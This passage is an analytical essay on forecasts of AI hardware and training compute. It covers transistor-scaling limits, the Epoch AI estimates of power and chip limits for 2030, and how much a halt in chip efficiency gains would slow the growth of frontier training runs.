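The outcome depends on which number formats count. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 400 watts. Rubin does 2.2 to 2.9 times as many per joule at 16 bits, well short of tenfold. If its 4-bit operations also count, the gain is already about 20-fold.

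### A plateau near the size of an atom

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu tried to predict when GPUs would stop getting faster. They used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and narrowed 21 candidate features to two, transistor size and number of cores. Adding more features did not improve the fit enough to justify a more complicated model. The number of cores alone explained 94 percent of the variation in the logarithm of speed.

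They then projected both features forward until each reached a limit. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still fit more cores onto a chip by building each core from fewer transistors. The lowest count in the data was 600,000 transistors per core for any GPU and 2.4 million for a GPU used for machine learning, so they assumed the limit would be near these figures. They repeated the projection 1,000 times with different trends and limits. In the median case, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and cores stop multiplying in 2033. Projected GPU performance plateaus between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32.

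For the smallest possible transistor, they surveyed earlier estimates and settled on a range of roughly 0.7 to 3 nanometres. The lower figure is close to the size of a few silicon atoms. Several problems arise before that point:

- **Tunnelling.** When a barrier is only a few atoms thick, electrons pass through it even when the transistor is off.
- **Thermal noise.** The smaller a transistor is, the less energy it takes to switch, and Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* counts the point at which random heat could flip it among the physical limits.
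- **Uneven printing.** Random variation in the light and in the light-sensitive coating matters more as the pattern gets finer.

Laboratories have built transistors with parts a single atom thick, but Hobbhahn and Besiroglu gave these little weight because they doubted that anyone could mass-produce them reliably.

The model measures transistors by the number in the node's name, which is a weakness. The researchers justified this by showing that the number had historically moved in step with a transistor's smallest dimension. But the A5 node on imec's roadmap has a nominal size of 0.5 nanometres, below the model's absolute minimum, while the industry expects gates to still be 38 nanometres apart in 2037.

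Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledge that they did not model heat explicitly, although some of the size limits they used reflect it. They also assumed that transistors would keep shrinking at the pace of the previous 15 years, while noting that research costs might prevent this. Their model therefore leaves out fab costs, and it also leaves out stacked chips.

Their estimate of price-performance seems to contain a mistake. They give 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar for a GPU at the limit, used for three years. But three years is about 95 million seconds, so that figure is the GPU's total output. At a price of $10,000, a dollar would buy only 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

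The ordinary FP32 circuits of the newest GPUs do roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at the bottom of the range Hobbhahn and Besiroglu predicted, so their forecast could still prove right. But it excludes tensor cores, the circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and do nearly all the arithmetic in AI training. AI training would therefore not slow down if ordinary FP32 performance stopped growing. Nvidia has devoted much of its effort to tensor cores and shorter number formats, and Rubin's speed is 4 times the top of the predicted range at 16 bits and 35 times at 4 bits.

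Other forecasts are unclear for the same reason. Epoch AI also reports an Intel projection that chips would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s around 2030. The H100 already reached that speed at 16 bits in 2023, but that speed would still be an ambitious target in ordinary FP32.

### The roadmap's moving date

The 2022 edition of the IRDS projected that the dimensions of chip features would stop shrinking around 2028. The forecast covers the width and spacing of lines, and density can still rise in other ways. Backside power delivery, for example, makes room for more transistors without making anything smaller.

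*The pace of progress, 4 years later* reports that the roadmap has since moved lines with a half-spacing of 8 nanometres from 2028 to 2033, and now schedules 7 nanometres for 2034. According to the roadmap, better design and advanced packaging have made finer lines less urgent. Veedrac leaves open whether the delay reflects stagnation or cheaper alternatives.

The delay supports both interpretations, but it is poor evidence that transistor scaling has more room than people thought, because the final dimension has hardly changed and the industry will take five years longer to reach it. The roadmap's forecast of a slowdown was correct. Its forecast of total density would be wrong if TSMC delivers A14 in 2028 and A13 in 2029, although the gains from those nodes are small.

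### Four limits on a training run in 2030

In a 2024 study for Epoch AI, Sevilla and colleagues estimated four limits separately and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 if developers were willing to pay for it.

| Limit | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
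| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not a supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits a run because a model learns from its data in batches, and each batch has to pass through all the layers before the next can start. Signals between chips take time, so only a certain number of batches fit into a run of fixed length. Larger batches help up to a point, after which they add little to what the model learns. The data limit is very uncertain because nobody knows how far images, video and AI-written text can supplement the text on the web.

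The study accounts for heat only through energy efficiency and for fab cost only through growth in wafer output. TSMC's capital spending grew 15 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, while its wafer capacity grew 8 percent a year. From 2023 to 2026, its spending has grown about 27 percent a year. If the ratio of capacity growth to spending growth has stayed the same, capacity should be growing by about 14 percent a year, well within the 5 to 20 percent that Sevilla and colleagues assumed.

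Their power estimate started from the 3 gigawatts that AI data centres in North America could use at the end of 2023. They expected the figure for the United States to reach about 30 gigawatts by 2030. They guessed that the largest company would have a third of that and could devote 80 percent of its share, or about 8 gigawatts, to one run.

Construction has gone much faster than forecast. By July 2026 AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" range. If OpenAI meets that forecast, it will reach 10 gigawatts three years before Sevilla and colleagues expected the largest company to do so. Much of this capacity will serve users and run experiments, and companies often miss their construction targets, but the central estimate for power already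 looks too low.

The largest individual sites are also roughly on schedule. The study predicted a 200-fold rise in power from Llama 3.1 405B's level, which requires growth of about 2.4-fold a year from 2024 to 2030. The record power of a single AI data centre has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months.

For chips, Sevilla and colleagues estimated how many leading-edge wafers the industry would make by 2030 and assumed that about a fifth of them would go to data-centre GPUs. They also allowed for competition between labs and for chips used to serve users. Their median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If TSMC used all its advanced capacity for GPUs, the limit would rise about tenfold.

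Chip production has also grown quickly. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. Analysts had expected Nvidia to ship that many H100s in all of 2024. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If chips became 1.35 times as efficient, as Dean assumed, the amount of AI silicon grew by about 90 percent, near the top of the 30 to 100 percent a year that Sevilla and colleagues expected for GPU output.

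Two years into the six-year forecast, power and chips are both growing at least as fast as it requires. This doesn't prove that anyone will carry out a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, because the study estimated only what would be feasible, and a lab with enough chips may prefer to use them for other things.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

At Dean's rate of 2.25-fold a year, the world's AI hardware would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. Measured growth was faster, at 2.6-fold, but that figure covers a single year and is based on 8-bit operations. If Dean's rate continued until the end of 2030, the world would have about 1.3 billion H100-equivalents. A lab that owned a fifth of them and used 80 percent of its share for training would be training on about 200 million, twice the median from Sevilla and colleagues.

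Forecasters have since given more attention to the length of training runs when estimating power. Sevilla and colleagues calculated that their 2030 run would need 6 gigawatts, assuming that runs became three times as long. In a report with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI expected run length to grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year, because developers don't want to spend a year training a model with outdated methods. At 10 percent a year, runs would be only 1.8 times as long after six years, and the same run would need about 10 gigawatts. The report estimates that the largest run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, assuming that chips keep getting more efficient at the historical rate and that developers keep moving to numbers with fewer bits.

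Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use a thousand times as much compute as the largest in 2025. It also projects that they will require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, so the forecast depends as much on funding as on engineering. It extends current trends and lists a shortage of chips or energy among the things that could interrupt them.

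Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to multiply their power capacity by 2.5 to 3 and their computing capacity by about 4 in 2026. Each watt would then provide 1.3 to 1.6 times as much computation as a year earlier. At A14's pace, new manufacturing processes would supply less than half of that gain. Nearly all the growth in this forecast comes from building more data centres and from improvements in chip design and number formats.

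Forecasts in FLOP can also understate progress. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer systems also have faster memory and better connections between chips. This matters more for running models than for training them, because arithmetic is more often the bottleneck in training.

### Holding everything else fixed

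Forecasters have repeatedly followed one measure of progress to its limit while holding the alternatives fixed. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu followed transistor size and core count but left out tensor cores and shorter number formats. The dark-silicon study held a chip's power at 125 watts. Sevilla and colleagues avoided most of this error by considering several limits at once, but they based their power estimate on utilities' plans from before AI companies began to spend so heavily. In each case, engineers or buyers found another way to get more computation, so the compute forecast was too low or soon became irrelevant.

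Optimists about transistors made a related mistake. Veedrac and the IRDS expected the industry to build much denser chips on schedule because physics allowed them. The industry instead put its effort into packaging, specialized circuits and larger chips, because these brought more performance for the money.

Forecasters can't correct for this by simply raising their estimates, because some of the alternatives, such as shorter number formats, will run out.

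## How much would a halt in transistor scaling slow training compute?

If transistors stopped improving now, the training compute of the largest AI models would grow about 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, as long as spending and electricity supply kept growing as fast as they have. After four years, labs would be four or five months behind the current trend. The same halt would slow growth far more once spending and electricity supply grow no faster than the economy, because better hardware would then be almost the only source of growth.

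### How fast AI compute is growing

Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more, according to Epoch AI. The rate for the last two years is less certain because the leading labs have published little about their models since early 2025, but growth in the hardware they use is a rough proxy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about fourfold growth a year, which is still a reasonable estimate for training, although OpenAI also uses many of these chips to serve customers.

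| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of AI models | 4.4-fold | since 2010 |
| All compute used by OpenAI | about 4-fold | 2023 to 2025 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | since August 2024 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3-fold | since mid-2024 |

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, from 100,000 H100-equivalents at xAI's Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI, it grew about sixfold in 2023, mainly because of Nvidia's H100, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and customers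 may have been waiting for the next generation, Rubin, for which Nvidia had not recorded any sales by the end of July.

The leading labs can increase their compute faster than chip sales grow only by using a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as everyone else's, at 2.5-fold to threefold a year. This slowdown is unrelated to transistors, but it would reduce the labs' growth by at least about as much as a complete halt in chip efficiency gains.

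### More chips and better chips

Google's TPUs are a small example of how to divide growth in computing power between more chips and more powerful chips. Shipments rose by about 65 percent from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The average chip was therefore 21 percent more powerful (2 ÷ 1.65). Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms give the fairest split. By that measure, the larger number of chips accounts for 72 percent of the growth, and a shift towards more powerful models accounts for the other 28 percent. A single quarter's change in the product mix is a poor guide to how fast the technology improves.

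Over longer periods, training compute has also grown because runs have become longer. Epoch AI finds that since 2018 the number of chips in the largest training runs has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of the runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. More chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for 27 percent. The three factors multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth Epoch AI measured directly, because data on one factor or another are missing for many models. Labs may also be running their chips closer to peak speed, with an improvement of about 10 percent a year, but figures for this are available for only 22 models.

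*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, finds that the number of chips and the performance of each chip contributed equally to the growth in the leading systems' computing performance, each rising 1.6-fold a year. It does not account for the length of training runs.

Part of the gain in speed per chip comes from using more electricity and more silicon, as Nvidia did between the H100 and Rubin. Gains of that kind don't help a developer that is short of electricity. The better measure is energy efficiency, and two other estimates of its growth come close to Epoch AI's 40 percent a year for leading chips:

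- In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, performance per watt rises 34 percent a year.
- The record for a data centre's power capacity doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI, while the record for computing power doubles every seven. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives 43 percent a year.

The data-centre figure depends on a few sites with different chips. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt in 2024. In March 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which uses its own Trainium chips, had only about 760, while xAI's Colossus 2 had 1,170. With enough power, a builder can set a record using chips that are hardly more efficient than the old ones.

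### If chips stopped improving

Training compute is power multiplied by efficiency, duration and the share of peak achieved. The power needed to train the largest models has been doubling every year, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. With efficiency also growing 1.4-fold, the three factors roughly account for the total:

**2 (power) × 1.4 (efficiency) × 1.4 (duration) ≈ 4**

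If efficiency stopped improving and the other factors kept growing, training compute would grow 2.9-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.4). Using the older estimate of 1.28-fold efficiency growth, based on chips released between 2010 and 2024, it would grow 3.1-fold. After t years, the largest run would be smaller than it would otherwise have been by a factor of 1.4^t or 1.28^t. The table also gives the delay, which is the extra time a lab would need to reach the compute it would otherwise have had after four years.

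| What stops improving | Gain lost per year | Growth left | Shortfall after 4 years | Shortfall after 10 years | Delay after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All efficiency, 2010–2024 rate | 1.28-fold | 3.1-fold | 2.7-fold | 12-fold | 10 months |
| All efficiency, latest rate | 1.40-fold | 2.9-fold | 3.8-fold | 29-fold | 15 months |
| Transistors only | 1.10 to 1.13-fold | 3.5 to 3.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.6-fold | 2.6 to 3.4-fold | 4 to 5 months |
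| All price-performance, long-run rate | 1.30-fold | 3.1-fold | 2.9-fold | 14-fold | 11 months |
| All price-performance, rate since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 2.7-fold | 4.9-fold | 54-fold | 19 months |

The transistor row uses the efficiency gain that TSMC promises for A14 and assumes that designers keep finding savings in number formats and circuits. Its estimate could be too low, because some of those savings need extra transistors. A more pessimistic estimate would attribute to transistors all the growth in chips' raw speed before tensor cores and shorter number formats, which Epoch AI puts at about 20 percent a year. The shortfall after four years would then be 2.1-fold. But 20 percent is too high for transistors alone, because chips also gained raw speed by becoming larger and using more power.

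The price-performance rows describe the same chips in dollars instead of joules, so their losses are not additional to those above. The long-run rate of 30 percent a year comes from Epoch AI's hardware database. Transistor scaling contributes to it mainly by making each chip faster, since at reported prices each transistor costs more on N2 than on N3. Silicon is such a small part of a GPU's price that buyers get most of the extra speed without paying more. If new processes add 10 percent a year to GPU speed, a halt would remove about 10 percent a year of growth in FLOP per dollar, roughly the same loss as in the transistor row.

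Training runs will probably stop getting longer before transistors stop improving, and that would slow the growth of training compute as much as a complete halt in efficiency gains. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and it expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029.

A simple model gives the same limit. Suppose a lab wants the best model it can have by a certain date, and must keep the chips and methods it begins with. A run of L years gains from lasting longer but has to begin earlier, with worse chips and methods. If those improve at a continuous rate g, the result is proportional to

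L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. With algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year and chips 30 percent more cost-effective, g is 1.10 + 0.26 and the best length is just under nine months. If chips stopped improving, it would rise to eleven months, because the lab would have less reason to wait. Runs would be about a quarter longer, which is enough to make up for two years without better transistors, but a lab can only gain this once.

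### When spending and electricity level off

The scenario in the ten-year column cannot last long. Once training runs stop getting longer, fourfold annual growth in training compute requires 2.9 times as much power each year, even if chips keep improving. A lab that starts with 1 gigawatt would need 36,000 gigawatts ten years later, which is 30 times the generating capacity of the United States.

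Money would become a limit about as quickly. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output. Once the leading labs use most of the chips, fourfold annual growth in training compute would require this spending to roughly triple each year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI speeds up economic growth dramatically. A complete halt in chip improvement in 2027 would barely change when money becomes the limit, because annual spending would pass $10 trillion only about five months sooner.

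After that point, the shortfall stays the same size but the delay becomes much longer, because the lab's other inputs grow too slowly to make it up quickly. The table compares a lab whose other inputs together grow 2.9-fold a year with one whose other inputs grow 3 percent a year, about as fast as the world economy.

| | Other inputs grow 2.9-fold | Other inputs grow 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth with 40 percent efficiency gains | 4-fold | 1.44-fold |
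| Compute growth without better transistors | 3.5 to 3.6-fold | 1.28 to 1.31-fold |
| Compute growth without any efficiency gains | 2.9-fold | 1.03-fold |
| Delay after ten years without better transistors | 9 to 12 months | 3.5 to 5 years |
| Delay after ten years without any efficiency gains | 3 years | over 100 years |

The delays without better transistors again assume that design gains continue. If those run out too, the outcome is closer to the bottom row.

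If spending levelled off, growth in the world's AI hardware would take several years to slow. Suppose spending has grown 70 percent a year, roughly the recent rate for the largest cloud companies, chips have become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, and each chip lasts five years. Spending then stops growing. Most of the chips in use are recent because earlier purchases were much smaller, so for a while new chips far outnumber those that wear out. If chips keep improving at the same rate, the total stock of compute grows fivefold over the next four years and 24-fold over ten. If chips stop improving when spending stops growing, the stock grows 2.8-fold in four years and then stays the same.

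Owners would probably keep chips longer if new ones were no better. With a lifetime of eight years, the stock would still level off, but at about 4.4 times its starting size, so a halt would limit compute less than the five-year figure suggests.

### A training run on 1 gigawatt

The effect is easiest to see in a training run whose power supply cannot grow. The calculation takes a site with 1 gigawatt, including networking and cooling. Nvidia's specification of 2,500 watts per Rubin GPU gives 400,000 of them. Each does 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, so the whole site does 7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at peak. The lab achieves 40 percent of peak and trains for 100 days, or 8.6 million seconds:

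**10⁹ watts × 7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule × 0.4 × 8.6 × 10⁶ seconds = 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP**

That is 600 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, although Llama's operations used 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's power specification may also be too low. The cooling that Supermicro provides for a full rack implies 3,150 watts per GPU, which would make the run a fifth smaller.

| Training run on 1 gigawatt (FLOP) | Now | After 4 years | After 10 years |
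|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 40 percent a year | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 9.3 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Transistors stop, design keeps improving | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 5.7 to 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 to 2.7 × 10²⁹ |
| All efficiency gains stop | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 2.4 × 10²⁸ |

To match the middle row after ten years, designers would have to make chips 8.5 to 11 times as efficient without better transistors, which is about all of the tenfold gain that Dally thinks they have left.

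A lab with more power can already do much larger runs on Rubin. Sevilla and colleagues projected a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run for 2030 and expected it to need 6 gigawatts. A run of that size on Rubin would need about 3.1 gigawatts for nine months at the same share of peak. It would need less power partly because it would last longer than they assumed, and partly because Rubin, on Nvidia's figures, is already about 1.5 times as efficient as they assumed chips would be in 2030. So if labs can train large models on 8-bit numbers, the 6-gigawatt estimate no longer depends on further improvement in chips.

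Most data centres are also far behind the newest chips. By Nvidia's figures, a Rubin site has about 3,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, three times as many as Colossus 2 had in early 2026. Operators could therefore get several more years of growth from the same electricity by replacing old chips, even if no one ever made a better chip than Rubin.

### The heat limit as a shortage of power plants

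Cooling rarely limits today's flat chips, so the heat limit affects projections mainly through the extra electricity that less efficient chips need. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its compute grew 17-fold over those two years. Without any gain in efficiency, the same growth would have taken 3.4 gigawatts. (Epoch AI worked out the compute from the power and a likely mix of chips, so the two figures are not independent.)

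AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and energy efficiency 1.4-fold, AI will need about 190 gigawatts three years later. Without efficiency gains, it would need about 530 gigawatts, more than the 477 gigawatts the United States generated on average in 2023. Neither figure is likely for 2028, since even 190 gigawatts would require an enormous building programme. Compute would grow more slowly instead.

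Power demand would rise this much only if manufacturers made enough extra chips to replace the missing improvement. If fabs and packaging plants were already at full capacity, they could not make those extra chips. The world would then have less compute than if scaling had continued, but would use the same amount of electricity, because each chip would do less work for the same power.

Huawei built a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, even though its chips are less efficient and United States export controls keep it from using TSMC's newest processes. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that by February 2026 it had about 150 megawatts of power, 16 percent as much as Colossus 2. Huawei therefore needs more than twice as much electricity for the same computation. Older transistors may explain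 only part of this gap, because Huawei's chips also differ in design and memory, and the power estimates are rough.

Epoch AI expected the equipment that powers a training run to cost around 40 percent as much as its GPUs by 2030. If efficiency stopped improving for four years while GPUs kept getting cheaper per FLOP at the usual rate, a given amount of computation would need 3.8 times as much power equipment as it otherwise would, and the combined cost of GPUs and power equipment would be about 80 percent higher. Construction time may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took around five years to build, while a developer can turn empty land into a working data centre in less than two years.

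### Whether power or chips run out first

In 2024, Sevilla and colleagues expected power to limit training runs before chips did. Many people in the industry still agree. Epoch AI called power a key constraint when it introduced its data-centre database in late 2025. Latitude Media reported that the largest cloud companies were naming capacity as their limiting factor in every quarterly earnings call, and that nobody expected this to change soon. But capacity can also mean chips or finished buildings, so the calls are weaker evidence of a power limit than they seem.

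Developers also plan much more data centre capacity than they will probably build. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to complete half of the proposed sites above 100 megawatts and half of the completed sites to reach their planned power, and therefore expects operators to use only about 25 percent of the planned power. This estimate is probably too low because it leaves out the power used by sites that open but don't reach their planned power. Proposals can also fail for lack of money or customers.

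The evidence that chip supply is a tighter limit than power has become stronger. A newsletter listed by Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that packaging and memory limited the output of AI chips that year, and TSMC has been short of capacity throughout 2026. If power were the tighter limit, many finished chips should be waiting for somewhere to run. But at CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, the time from delivery to earning money fell from about three months in May 2025 to weeks by the end of the year. CoreWeave may order chips only when it has power for them, however, so the shorter wait doesn't rule out a power shortage.

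Large sites have also received power quickly. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026. By November it had about 0.8, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That ranking puts New Carlisle first, with just over 1 gigawatt for its computing hardware.

The sites under construction suggest slower growth after that. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That would be 2.2 times the current record about a year and a half later, whereas the recent trend would give 3.5 times. But Epoch AI counts only projects already under construction, and a company that broke ground in early 2027 could still finish in time to beat Fairwater. The slowdown is a reason to doubt that power will keep doubling every ten months, but it could disappear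 as companies start new projects.

Chips seem to be the tighter limit for the industry as a whole in 2026, while power limits particular companies and places. If chips stopped becoming more efficient, power could become the tighter limit overall, because manufacturers would eventually add fabs and packaging plants to compensate, and every extra chip would need electricity.

### What the calculation leaves out

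Progress in AI also depends on algorithms, which have become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, four or five months of improvements to algorithms would make up for four years without better transistors. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a hardware slowdown could eventually slow those improvements too.

Labs also have to divide their chips between training and inference, which means running finished models for customers. Demand for the text that models produce seems to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to run them, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The price of an hour of GPU time rose about 30 percent in 2026. Suppose a lab's total compute grows fourfold a year, but the share left for training falls from a half to a quarter over four years because customers need more. Training compute then grows 3.4-fold a year, slightly less than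 if the share stayed constant and transistors stopped improving.

A fall in demand could slow the growth of training compute much more than a halt in transistor scaling would. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The companies that build most of the data centres are running out of spare cash. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. But in August it argued, from a study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

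But borrowing depends on investors' confidence, and a lab that has been quadrupling its compute each year gets most of that growth by spending more. If chips become 30 percent more cost-effective a year, the lab has to triple its spending annually. A single year without an increase would leave it with about a third of the compute it had planned, as large a loss as nine to twelve years without better transistors would cause.
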